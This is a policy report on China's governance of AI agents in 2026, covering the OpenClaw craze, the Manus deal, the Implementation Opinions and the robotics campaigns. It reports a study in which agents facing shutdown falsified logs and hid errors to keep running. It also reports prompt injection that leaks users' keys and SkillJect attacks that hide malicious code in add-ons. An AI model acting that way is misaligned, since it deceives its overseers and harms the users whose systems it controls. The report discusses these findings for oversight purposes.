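The craze peaked in March 2026. Hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for engineers to install the software, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, and one Beijing programmer's installation business took 7,000 orders within weeks. Technology companies then offered versions that people could get without queuing. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) lists a phone app from Alibaba, a web version from Baidu and a limited test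 by the phone maker Xiaomi, all in March. Honor and Huawei announced their own versions on 10 and 11 March.

Tencent launched its agent products on 10 March, including QClaw, which lets people control OpenClaw from a WeChat chat window, and WorkBuddy, which is for office tasks. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, promoted the range the next morning and hinted at more, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). Tencent had a commercial reason to hurry, since people who run agents in the cloud rent its servers. Agents also use far more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, than chatbots do. The founder of one Chinese software firm estimated that two OpenClaw tasks cost about 1 yuan with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one.

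Nobody has a firm count of users. The American security firm SecurityScorecard found 85,000 active copies in China in mid-March and 48,900 in the United States, which the Council on Foreign Relations cites as evidence of a Chinese lead. China Daily reported official monitoring data showing only about 23,000 in China, out of more than 200,000 worldwide. The official figure covers copies accessible from the internet, so it would miss many that run behind a firewall, and both figures are for copies, not people. Even the higher one is tiny compared with the 602 million people who were using generative AI in China in December 2025. The queues are evidence of great curiosity about agents, but not of everyday use.

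Some of the enthusiasm was also organised. Tencent's installation sessions drew retirees and students. TechRadar's *Why is OpenClaw so popular in China?* cites a report that companies and local governments deliberately built momentum around the legislature's annual session. A state-backed computing platform gave each user 10 million free tokens, valid for two weeks.

### Protecting users or protecting traffic

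Chinese experts disagree about whether the apps blocked the Doubao phone to protect their users or their business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told a forum in Beijing that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". An app such as Taobao earns money when people open it, browse and see advertisements. If an assistant does the browsing, the assistant's maker decides which shop the customer reaches. Sun (2025) describes this as a fight over users' attention and the distribution of traffic.

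Tencent's record supports the commercial explanation. In 2017 Tencent reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that used WeChat conversations to suggest restaurants. In 2020 it blocked links from Alibaba's and ByteDance's office apps. In both cases it cited privacy when a competitor was trying to reach users through WeChat.

This explanation fits the banks less well, because they do not depend on advertising or compete with ByteDance for attention. They could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, which deprived them of one of their main defences against fraud. WeChat has a similar problem, since it also handles payments. A security system built to detect software imitating a person might log out the Doubao phone regardless of who made it, which would be consistent with Tencent's denial. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) likewise attributes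 the warnings and logouts to the assistant's imitation of human interaction.

The platforms' next actions count against security as the only explanation. Alibaba's apps blocked a rival's shopping agent in December, and Alibaba promoted its own in January. Tencent brought OpenClaw to WeChat in the same week that the national emergency team warned about the software. QClaw has a reasonable defence, because it receives its owner's orders through the chat window and so doesn't need to move through WeChat reading everything on the screen. But this arrangement also leaves Tencent in control of the channel.

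Security therefore seems enough to justify the banks' blocks, and probably limits on payments anywhere. It is a weaker reason to stop an agent from logging in to look at ticket prices. A platform mainly concerned with safety could publish its conditions and admit any agent that met them, including a competitor's. Regulators could require this. In 2021 MIIT campaigned against the "walled gardens" of Tencent and Alibaba, and the Council on Foreign Relations suggests the authorities could eventually demand more openness so that agents can spread.

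ByteDance also has a commercial interest in where people shop. It owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which has a large shopping business, and its assistant, Doubao, could favour Douyin when choosing where to buy. Sacks reports proposals to treat agents as gatekeepers under competition law, so that Doubao could not steer users to Douyin's shop.

### Warnings from Beijing and subsidies from Shenzhen

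The authorities reacted to OpenClaw much faster than to the Doubao phone, though they mostly issued advice. The national computer emergency team called the software's default security settings "extremely fragile", according to Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*. Yicai Global's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* relays the team's two examples of harm: attackers can hide instructions in a web page that make the agent leak the keys to the user's system, and the agent can misread an order and delete important files. MIIT's vulnerability database followed with "six dos and six don'ts", including installing official updates and giving the agent as few permissions as possible.

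| Date (2026) | Issuer | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | National computer emergency team | The public | Warning |
| Days before 11 March | Chinese authorities, in private notices | State agencies, state firms and banks | Varied: warning, prior approval or ban |
| 11 March | MIIT's vulnerability database | Users | Advice |
| 13 March | Information centre of the Ministry of Public Security | The public | Warning |
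| 22 March | Emergency team and Cyberspace Security Association of China | Users, companies, cloud providers and developers | Advice |
| 31 March | TC260 | People and organisations that deploy open-source agents | Draft guidance |

Of the steps in the table, only the private notices had real force. They varied, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* makes them sound uniform. Some notices warned staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Others required prior approval, and some told staff who had already installed it to notify their superiors, who would check it and might remove it. Certain employees of state banks and agencies faced an outright ban, which extended to personal phones on the employer's network. One person said the ban also covered the families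 of military personnel. Several schools also banned the software, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Private citizens could still use OpenClaw at home. The police ministry's centre warned that many installations were directly exposed to the internet, as Cui (2026) reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, but it left owners to fix them. The People's Bank of China issued a separate warning about AI in finance. TC260's draft covered "shadow agents" that employees install without approval, but excluded commercialised systems, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). It therefore gave little guidance to people who bought a finished agent from a technology company.

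Running the agent in the cloud, as many of the Chinese versions did, protects the files on a user's laptop but not an email or bank account that the user has connected to the agent. Engineers at ByteDance's cloud business cautioned that running OpenClaw in the cloud is still risky without strict isolation and logs of what the agent does.

Local governments were meanwhile offering money for the same software. On 7 March Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published ten draft measures to attract developers and one-person companies. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) sets out the terms:

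- free help with installing OpenClaw;
- three months of free computing power for one-person companies;
- a subsidy of 30 percent on their use of language models, up to 1 million yuan a year;
- up to 2 million yuan for companies that contribute important code;
- up to 10 million yuan of equity investment in promising projects.

Two days later, a high-tech zone in Wuxi, near Shanghai, drafted 12 measures worth up to 5 million yuan per recipient, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The measures covered compliance as well as growth.

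The subsidies and the restrictions could coexist because Longgang was paying start-ups to build products, while the notices protected the computers of banks and ministries. The division was not strict, however. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* reports that a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission ran an OpenClaw training session. Longgang presented its draft as part of AI Plus, which set adoption targets that local officials had to pursue. The security notices gave those officials reason to be careful about their own computers but did not lower the targets.

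### Why Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus

In late December 2025 Meta bought Manus, a company whose agent carries out long office tasks on its own, for more than $2 billion. Manus had started in Beijing, but by then it had closed its Chinese entity, moved its core team to Singapore and set up a new holding structure abroad. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

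China's commerce ministry announced in January that it would examine whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with Chinese law. In March the Financial Times reported that the NDRC had called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and that the authorities had then barred them from leaving the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus Executives* (2026). On 27 April the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Its one-line statement gave no reasons, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the deal had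 complied fully with the law.

The legal basis was the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since 2021. They require a foreign buyer to file for review before it takes control of a business in certain sensitive fields, including important information technology and key technologies. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that a buyer with less than half the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the business's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The NDRC and the commerce ministry run the reviews jointly and can order the parties to return things to how they were before the deal.

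These rules cover foreign investment in China, but Meta had formally bought a company in Singapore. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) concludes that the NDRC disregarded the corporate structure and considered where the engineers had developed the technology. This is the lawyers' inference, but it is difficult to see how the rules could have applied otherwise. Zhou believes the deal also raised export-control concerns. Morgan Lewis points out that China's list of controlled technologies does not include agents or language models, and that export controls give no power to unwind a completed sale. Neither limit applied under the investment rules.

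A government's ability to enforce an order against companies abroad depends on how much leverage it has over them. Morgan Lewis lists possible sources of leverage, including Meta's business in China and the founders' families there. If the Financial Times report was correct, two founders were also in China and could not leave.

The order worked. In June Manus's early investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy it back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus told its users that it would become independent again and delete some of the data generated since the sale, according to Cheng's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). In October its parent company raised more than US$500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent,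 according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026) puts Manus's reported value at about twice what Meta had paid.

China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets the prohibition as a sign that Beijing now considers agents a strategically sensitive industry. One unexplained decision is limited evidence for this, and the buyer's nationality probably mattered as much as the product. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, denied that China was forbidding AI companies to go abroad, but justified the decision by citing intense international competition in AI. The United States similarly reviews foreign purchases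 of its technology companies, and since January 2025 it has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI. Those restrictions had given start-ups like Manus a reason to leave China. Beijing's order covered who could own an agent company but not how its agents should behave, which the three authorities addressed eleven days later in the Implementation Opinions.

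## China's policy on AI agents, May 2026

The Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026 consist of 38 numbered items. Half describe kinds of work in which the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT want to see agents used, from crop breeding to court cases. Ten concern safety and oversight, and the other nine cover research, standards and support for the industry. These proportions suit a document meant to carry out AI Plus. Geopolitechs, which translated the full text, sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

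### Three classes of decision

Item 6 sorts decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those the agent may make once the user has authorised it, and those the agent makes by itself. An agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised. The user keeps the right to know what the agent is doing and has the final say, even when the agent acts by itself.

The document does not assign any particular action to a class. For the weekend in Xi'an, a cautious developer might let the agent compare trains freely, require it to ask before paying, and let only the traveller decide whether to borrow money for the trip. A bolder developer might also let the agent pay without asking, and item 6 does not clearly rule this out. It is also unclear whether regulators, standards bodies or developers should decide which class each action belongs to.

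The traveller's control over the agent depends largely on how broad an authorisation can be. If, on the first day, she ticks a box allowing any purchase under 2,000 yuan, the agent can buy the wrong ticket weeks later without exceeding its authority. Asking her about every purchase would give her more control, but people who see the same request twenty times a day tend to approve it without reading it.

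The user's final say also depends on when she can use it. If the agent puts a meeting on the wrong day of her calendar, she can move it afterwards, but overruling the agent does little good once it has bought a non-refundable ticket or deleted a file. She has a real final say over actions like these only if the agent asks first, which in practice takes them out of the autonomous class. Item 6 does not distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions, although a technical standard could.

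### Keeping a record of what an agent did

Item 7 calls for guardrails on agents' behaviour and for ways to verify and trace what they have done. The part on tracing is weaker than a duty to keep logs, because the authorities want to "explore" blockchain and related technologies only in key application scenarios.

In a blockchain, each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it. Anyone who later changes an entry breaks its match with the code in the next one, and other parties hold copies that would expose the change. A hospital could use such a record to prove what its agent recommended on a particular morning. But the technique cannot guarantee that an entry was true or complete when it was written.

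This is a practical problem, because agents can falsify their own records. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises a study in which researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models as agents in dilemmas where only a malicious action would complete the task. Eight of the ten had misalignment rates above 65 percent. Agents that saw signs they might be shut down would falsify logs and hide errors to keep running. The dilemmas were deliberately extreme, so the rates do not predict how an office agent normally behaves. But the results are a good reason to use records from systems that the agent cannot edit, such as a bank's server.

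Item 2 calls for tools that detect an agent's improper behaviour, block it and help the system recover. Chinese researchers have made some progress on such tools. The same newsletter describes a Tianjin University system that detects an incident while the agent is running, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at each stage. Attack methods have also improved. SkillJect, which hides malicious code in the add-on packages that coding agents use, succeeded 95 percent of the time across four models, compared with 11 percent for simple injected instructions. Item 9 calls for tighter security around such add-ons but sets no test for them.

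### Oversight by sector

Item 11 sets tiers of oversight for agents based on where people use them and what harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit, and apply filing, testing and recall requirements. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, companies assess their own compliance, report information and follow the rules of the platforms that distribute their agents. The tier does not depend on the computing power used to train the model, which determines whether California's SB 53 applies.

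The text does not list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects them to include finance, healthcare, government services, the courts, transport, energy and public security. The closest the text comes to a list is in item 3, which supports mandatory standards in four fields, including healthcare but not finance or the courts.

#### An office assistant

Suppose a company in Hangzhou buys an agent that reads its staff's email, drafts replies and arranges meetings. Because the agent does office work, its developer would do the checks. The developer could also pay a third party to test the agent, and item 12 calls for testing bodies to recognise one another's certificates. Under item 14, industry groups would run a voluntary credit-rating scheme and mark down companies that hide defects or trick users into spending. The older filing rules would still apply if the developer offered the agent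 to the public and it could influence public opinion.

The same software could fall into the stricter tier if a ministry or state bank installed it. Some of the private notices about OpenClaw in March already treated such workplaces differently from ordinary offices. Even in Hangzhou, the label "lower-risk" understates the risk of this agent. It can open confidential files, read strangers' messages and send email, so, like a phone agent, it is vulnerable to hidden instructions. Classifying agents mainly by sector can miss risks that come from their permissions.

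#### A loan-approval agent

A bank's agent might read applications, check income records and approve or refuse small loans. Item 21 promotes agents that help identify risks in credit approval, which is a narrower job than making the decision. Item 3 does not mention finance, but lending would almost certainly fall in the strict tier. The CAC and the financial regulator would have to decide whether an agent may approve loans or only advise a loan officer. If they let agents approve loans, they could require the developer to file and test the agent before the bank used it.

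If a bank's agent refused someone's application, the user's final say would do little for the applicant, because the user is presumably the bank. The applicant's protection comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets people demand an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects them, and refuse to accept a decision that a machine made alone.

#### A hospital agent

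Item 26 promotes agents that analyse scans, help with diagnosis, draft treatment plans and schedule surgery. Healthcare is on item 3's list, so a hospital agent would probably face mandatory standards as well as filing and testing. Because the tiers depend on use, officials could in principle set lighter rules for scheduling, which resembles office work, than for diagnosis, where a mistake can kill. But a scheduling mistake can also be dangerous if it delays an urgent operation.

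Recall would be most useful here. If a new version missed a certain kind of tumour, it would do so in every hospital that had installed it. The Implementation Opinions do not define a recall of software, but it would presumably mean withdrawing the faulty version or restoring an earlier one. A doctor can overrule the diagnostic agent and is trained to know when to do so. A patient who uses an agent to interpret a test report has the same right but may not notice a mistake. That may be why the authorities want to develop this second kind of agent only "gradually".

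The Beijing traveller's own agent does not clearly belong to either tier, since it is not an office tool and may not count as part of a sensitive sector. It can spend her savings, but Item 22 promotes agents for shopping and paying bills without adding specific safeguards for payments.

### A registry for agents that deal with each other

The authorities also expect agents to deal directly with each other. Item 4 calls the future network of such agents the "intelligent internet" and proposes platforms where agents would register. Registration would give an agent a digital identity and list its capabilities. Other parties could look up its developer, protocols and compliance certificates. Filing, by contrast, is a check before launch and does not help agents recognise each other.

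The traveller's agent could search the registry for a hotel's booking agent, confirm it belonged to the hotel, and exchange dates and prices in a format both could read. The authorities want to promote AIP, a protocol for such exchanges whose name Sinocism translates as the Agent Interconnection Protocol. They also want to use IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, which has enough addresses to give every agent its own. Payments between agents and ways to resolve conflicts are still subjects for research.

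On 26 June the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees national standards, acted on part of this plan by releasing a seven-part standard on how agents connect. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that it covers the overall architecture, identity codes and agents' use of tools. The state broadcaster reported that the standard would create a unified identity system for all agents and cut companies' development costs. Cao calls the standard a guideline, which suggests that companies don't have to follow it.

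An identity system would have helped the banks that blocked the Doubao phone, because a bank that recognised an agent could let it check a balance but not transfer money. Identity checks would not stop every attack, since an agent that follows a hidden instruction from a dishonest hotel still has a valid identity.

It also would not settle the commercial dispute, since WeChat could recognise a rival's agent and still block it. Item 22 promotes agents that carry out tasks across apps and devices, as ByteDance's Doubao phone did, but the authorities did not require any app to give such agents access. Item 35 only encourages app companies and device makers to look for mutually beneficial ways to cooperate.

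### Nineteen areas of work for agents

The nineteen areas fall into five groups.

| Group | Areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Research; product development | Planning and running experiments; writing and testing software |
| Industry | Manufacturing; energy and resources; transport; farming; finance | Dispatching electricity; diagnosing crop pests |
| Consumption | Personal devices; culture and tourism; commercial services | Paying bills; guiding tourists; cleaning by robot |
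| Public welfare | Education; healthcare; employment; information services | Marking homework; helping to recover unpaid wages |
| Social governance | Government services; courts; public safety; cities; tendering | Assisting with official approvals; reviewing evidence |

The instructions are more tentative for some uses than for others. Officials are to "develop" agents that schedule factory production but only to "explore" agents that assist with official approvals and court cases. In Sinocism's translation, the opening principles include "proceeding from the easy to the difficult". The authorities set no adoption target for any of the nineteen areas, but they promise a system of indicators to measure how agents develop.

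Items 36 and 37 propose creating demand through app stores for agents, public tenders, competitions to solve set problems, and pilot projects in important industries. Item 34 encourages compatibility with open-source chips and operating systems, which Geopolitechs links to Beijing's wish to depend less on foreign technology.

Several of the proposed agents would do the state's work. Item 28 includes agents that moderate online content and carry out "public opinion guidance". Item 31 calls for better recognition of abnormal behaviour to protect public security. The user in these cases is an official or a platform, so item 6 gives them the final say and does nothing for people whose posts an agent removes.

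### Did the document become enforceable on 15 July?

Some commentaries describe the Implementation Opinions as law that took effect in the summer. Nair (2026), in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, writes that they are one of two "binding regulations" that China activated on 15 July 2026. Nair also presents item 6 as a duty on developers and describes filing as mandatory in healthcare, finance and other sectors.

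The text does not support this, as it contains no effective date or penalties. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, a tracker entry on the document, records only its adoption on 8 May. Xinhua's English report called the document "guidelines". Asked what would happen next, a CAC official told reporters that the three authorities would improve supporting policies. Opinions of this kind cannot create new legal duties by themselves, so a company could not have broken this one on 15 July.

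The date comes from a separate departmental rule, the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which the CAC and four other authorities issued on 10 April. It covers services, such as AI companions and virtual partners, that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rule excludes work assistants, customer service and other services without such interaction. It therefore does not cover most agents that book tickets or pay invoices.

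Two large companies made the confusion more likely. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the "agent" functions of their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, on 15 July. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that Qwen would disable its human-like and user-created agents earlier, on 10 July. Chinese chatbot apps also use the word for agent, *zhinengti*, for characters that users design and talk to. A headline about companies shutting down agents could therefore easily suggest that a law had come into force on software that carries out tasks, such as booking tickets.

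The new rule was probably not the only reason for the closures. Doubao told users it was adjusting its product. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator interviewed for *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. Some users objected to losing characters they had talked to for a long time.

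### The rules on human-like services

These rules are an example of binding Chinese regulation aimed at a particular harm. A provider must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has completed these steps before listing its app.

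Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services. Every user must be able to leave easily, and the character may not try to prolong the conversation. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must issue a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The rule also forbids emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions, which would matter if a companion could also make purchases.

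Regulators relaxed some requirements in their December 2025 draft. The draft would have required a person to take over the conversation in an emergency, such as when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The final rule requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and get in touch with a guardian or emergency contact. According to the AI Safety in China newsletter, the changes removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, but made protections for children stricter.

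Where no other law sets a penalty, the fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), a negligible amount for a company as large as ByteDance. Officials can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much more serious penalty. The Implementation Opinions do not authorize officials to impose either penalty when an agent empties a bank account.

Older laws would still apply to such an agent. Reed Smith warns multinational companies that deploying agents in China exposes them to risks under existing Chinese law. A developer that leaked the traveller's messages could face claims under the Personal Information Protection Law, and a court could order it to pay compensation under the Civil Code. The amended Cybersecurity Law adds little for now. Its new article on AI contains no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in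 China's AI Governance*.

### Standards and pledges, up to December 2026

Much of the later work on agents consisted of technical guidance and industry promises. TC260 had prepared for it in the spring with a 90-page report identifying 11 security threats in how agents perceive, plan, remember and act. It proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, including one for classifying agent applications by security level. That standard might eventually supply the detail missing from item 11.

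| Date (2026) | Issuer | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | State Administration for Market Regulation | Agents' identities and connections | National standard |
| 1 July | TC260 | Deploying and using agents securely | Guidance |
| July | China Internet Association | Protecting personal information | Industry pledge |
| 29 July | TC260 | AI browsers; interactions between agents | Draft guidance |
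| 4 November | 20 organisations | Trust, interoperability, security and user rights | Industry pledge |

The guidance of 1 July is the final version of the draft that TC260 published during the OpenClaw craze. It guides users from assessing an agent to retiring it, according to *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* by USITO, a trade group for American technology companies in China. Retirement is easy to overlook, but an unused agent may still hold passwords and access to accounts. The drafts of 29 July are aimed more at suppliers, with advice for companies that provide AI browsers, agents and the tools that agents use, according to USITO's *Call for Comments* (2026).

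The industry pledges follow item 13, which asked companies and trade associations to write their own rules. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported the first in July. In November, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi joined a broader pledge led by a research institute under MIIT. They promised to accept oversight by industry associations and the public, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). One of the pledge's eight measures is interoperability between companies' systems. Tencent signed even though WeChat had blocked the Doubao phone eleven months earlier, but the pledge leaves Tencent free to choose which agents to admit.

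None of the documents in the table is a departmental rule, so none could by itself make the filing, testing and recalls in item 11 new duties. Regulators appear to have focused their enforcement elsewhere. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labels on AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

One binding measure from the spring could apply to some agents before launch. It requires universities, research institutes and companies whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up committees to review projects. Certain high-risk projects also need a further review by experts. Item 5 calls for policy on agents to fit with this system.

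A general AI law could provide firmer powers. China Policy notes that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation. Legal scholars published model laws, but two articles in state media in April argued that a single comprehensive law would be too rigid for such fast-changing technology.

### American documents on agents

In a working paper covering thirteen instruments, Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Penn State, compared the Implementation Opinions with documents from other governments and organisations. The American documents are Trump's executive order of June 2026, Biden's order of 2023, and a national security memorandum from each president. Backer finds that governments use the same words, such as oversight and accountability, for different purposes. In his reading, China's purpose is socialist modernisation coordinated by the party-state,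 while the American purpose combines "market sovereignty" with national security. Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026) gives the paper's abstract.

The two countries' use of the word "oversight" supports this. In the Implementation Opinions, it includes a user's right to overrule an agent and a regulator's power to test one in a hospital. In Trump's order of June 2026, it mainly means classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Backer also suggests the practical differences may be smaller than the rhetoric implies. This seems right for everyday agents, since neither government had adopted a binding national rule on when an agent must ask its user before paying.

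Backer's most troubling question is what happens when agents do the work of government instead of assisting with it. Backer thinks none of the instruments deals with this adequately. The Chinese document is a clear example because it promotes such agents but gives the final say to the officials who use them.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a closer American equivalent to the Chinese ministries' document than presidential orders are. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, launched it on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST wants to strengthen American leadership in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agents' security and identity. These subjects overlap heavily with items 3, 4 and 8 of the Chinese document.

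NIST began by consulting the public and industry. CAISI invited public comments on agent security by 9 March, and another part of NIST took comments until 2 April on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. CAISI also planned meetings from April with companies in finance, healthcare and education, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The meetings were meant to find out what was keeping these industries from adopting AI, particularly agents. China's authorities want agents in the same three industries, but they also reserve the right to decide which uses to permit in sensitive industries, a power NIST does not have.

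On 1 May the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, published joint advice for organisations adopting agents. NCSC's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the New Zealand edition, covers how to design, deploy and operate agents and assess their risks. It is much more like TC260's guidance of 1 July than a regulation. Nair cites a Congressional Research Service report that found no known US government guidance specifically on agents as of 6 July, which seems too strong given the joint advice.

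Both governments also want influence over the technical rules by which agents will communicate across borders. Geopolitechs notes that the Linux Foundation, an American organisation that supports open-source software, has started an association for agent standards, which Huawei and Lenovo have joined. China Mobile has taken a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's core standards. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 measures for testing an agent's security. It is an early draft without official standing, and it will expire on 6 January 2027 unless it is renewed or the task force takes it up.

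## How the Chinese state builds a robot industry, 2023 to 2026

China sets officials firmer targets for robots than the Implementation Opinions set for agents. In June 2026 MIIT and SASAC, which supervises state-owned enterprises, told ten provincial-level governments and a group of central state firms how many workplaces each had to open to robots, and gave them less than six months to report results. Over the previous three years, humanoid robots had gone from one ministry's project to a priority of the national five-year plan.

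### From a ministry's opinions to the five-year plan

MIIT published its Guiding Opinions on the Innovative Development of Humanoid Robots in autumn 2023. The ministry wanted Chinese companies to mass-produce humanoids by 2025 and to have a secure supply chain by 2027. The opinions divided the technical work into the robot's "brain", which interprets and plans tasks, its "cerebellum", which controls movement, and its limbs. They were not binding on companies, but they showed officials what to fund.

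In March 2025 the premier's annual work report to the legislature named embodied AI for the first time, alongside quantum technology, biomanufacturing and 6G. According to CGTN's *From trial to scale* (2026), the report presented embodied AI as a new engine of economic growth. Local governments draw on the work report when they write their own plans, so a mention there spreads quickly. Embodied AI appeared again in the 2026 report. Fujian, a province better known for electronics and trade, is now pushing into robotics, according to the World Internet Conference.

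The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions of January 2026 list pilot bases, training grounds and model production lines for humanoids, with typical manufacturing settings to come first, according to CSET's translation. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, then made embodied intelligence one of six top-priority future industries, according to China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*. Inclusion in the plan gives provincial officials a reason to keep spending on robots for five years, even if the first ones disappoint.

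### Who pays, who must act and what officials count

MERICS's *Embodied AI* describes national policies and funds that promote robotics, support research and help start-ups. The NDRC announced the largest fund, a state venture capital fund, in March 2025 and named embodied AI as one of its fields. The fund is meant to draw in nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over 20 years. The central government put in the first 100 billion yuan, raised through special treasury bonds, and expects local governments and private investors to add the rest. Fund managers must put at least 70 percent of the money into young companies. This helps start-ups survive until they have a product, but it doesn't help them find customers.

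Local subsidies, by contrast, usually require a company to spend its own money first. Minhang, a district of Shanghai, offers a typical package. Under its Economic Commission's measures of February 2026, a company that develops a core component, such as a joint or sensor, can recover up to 30 percent of its research costs, to a maximum of 30 million yuan, if it owns the intellectual property and has the product on sale. The district also pays up to 30 percent of computing power costs, to a maximum of 5 million yuan a year, and supports firms that buy a new robot product and adapt it successfully. The buyer and the maker must be unrelated, so that a corporate group can't collect the subsidy by selling robots to itself.

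The Shanghai government's *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality* (2025) offers computing vouchers of up to 40 million yuan a year to embodied AI companies that lease enough capacity. Besides subsidies, Hangzhou has China's first local regulation on the industry, which took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the Hangzhou government (2026). The city also has a pilot base whose operator links specialised firms so that they can offer a customer a complete system.

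Training grounds are the most expensive tool. There, people guide robots through tasks in copies of factories, shops and homes and record what happens. *Research Report on Embodied AI Training Grounds* (2026), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, is the fullest account. Robot makers that run their own grounds, including AgiBot and Galbot, contributed to the report, but it openly describes the grounds' problems. A site of several thousand square metres costs from tens of millions to over 100 million yuan, and the robots are the largest expense. In some places a local government provides the land or money and a robot company runs the site. In others a company pays for everything and keeps most of the data.

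| Tool | Who pays | Who must act | What officials count |
|---|---|---|---|
| National venture fund | Central government first, then local governments and private investors | Fund managers | Money invested, and the share in young companies |
| Local subsidies | City or district | Nobody; companies apply | Research costs, computing bills, products on sale |
| Training grounds | Local governments, companies or both | Site operators | Sites, hours of data, companies attracted |
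| June 2026 campaign | Provinces, state firms and robot users | Ten provincial-level governments and participating central state firms | Workplaces and robots deployed |

The targets officials set for training grounds affect what the grounds produce. China Daily reported that one province paid for a training ground from a special fund and wanted it to attract more than 30 companies and launch over 10 new robot products by 2027. An operator can meet both targets without producing any data that a robot maker would buy.

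### The June 2026 campaign

The first three tools increase the supply of robots, and the campaign that MIIT and SASAC announced on 9 June 2026 was meant to create demand for them. According to Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026), robots need experience in real workplaces to improve, but few customers want to be the test case. SASAC can tell state firms to take that role. In February, it had already guided some of them into an embodied intelligence consortium with private companies and universities.

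Ten places had to take part: Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan. Each had to select at least 20 real workplaces, covering at least two of the three fields of industry, services and specialised work such as disaster relief. Each participating central state firm had to select at least ten. The campaign then had four main steps, according to China Policy:

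1. The organisation that will use the robots forms a consortium with a robot maker or service provider, and with research bodies and suppliers of models and parts. The members agree in advance on who owns the results.
2. The user opens the workplace, changes it as little as possible, and supplies information about how the work is done.
3. The user or an outside body tests the robots for success rate, efficiency, safety, reliability and cost.
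4. If the robots pass, the province or state firm deploys them in similar workplaces.

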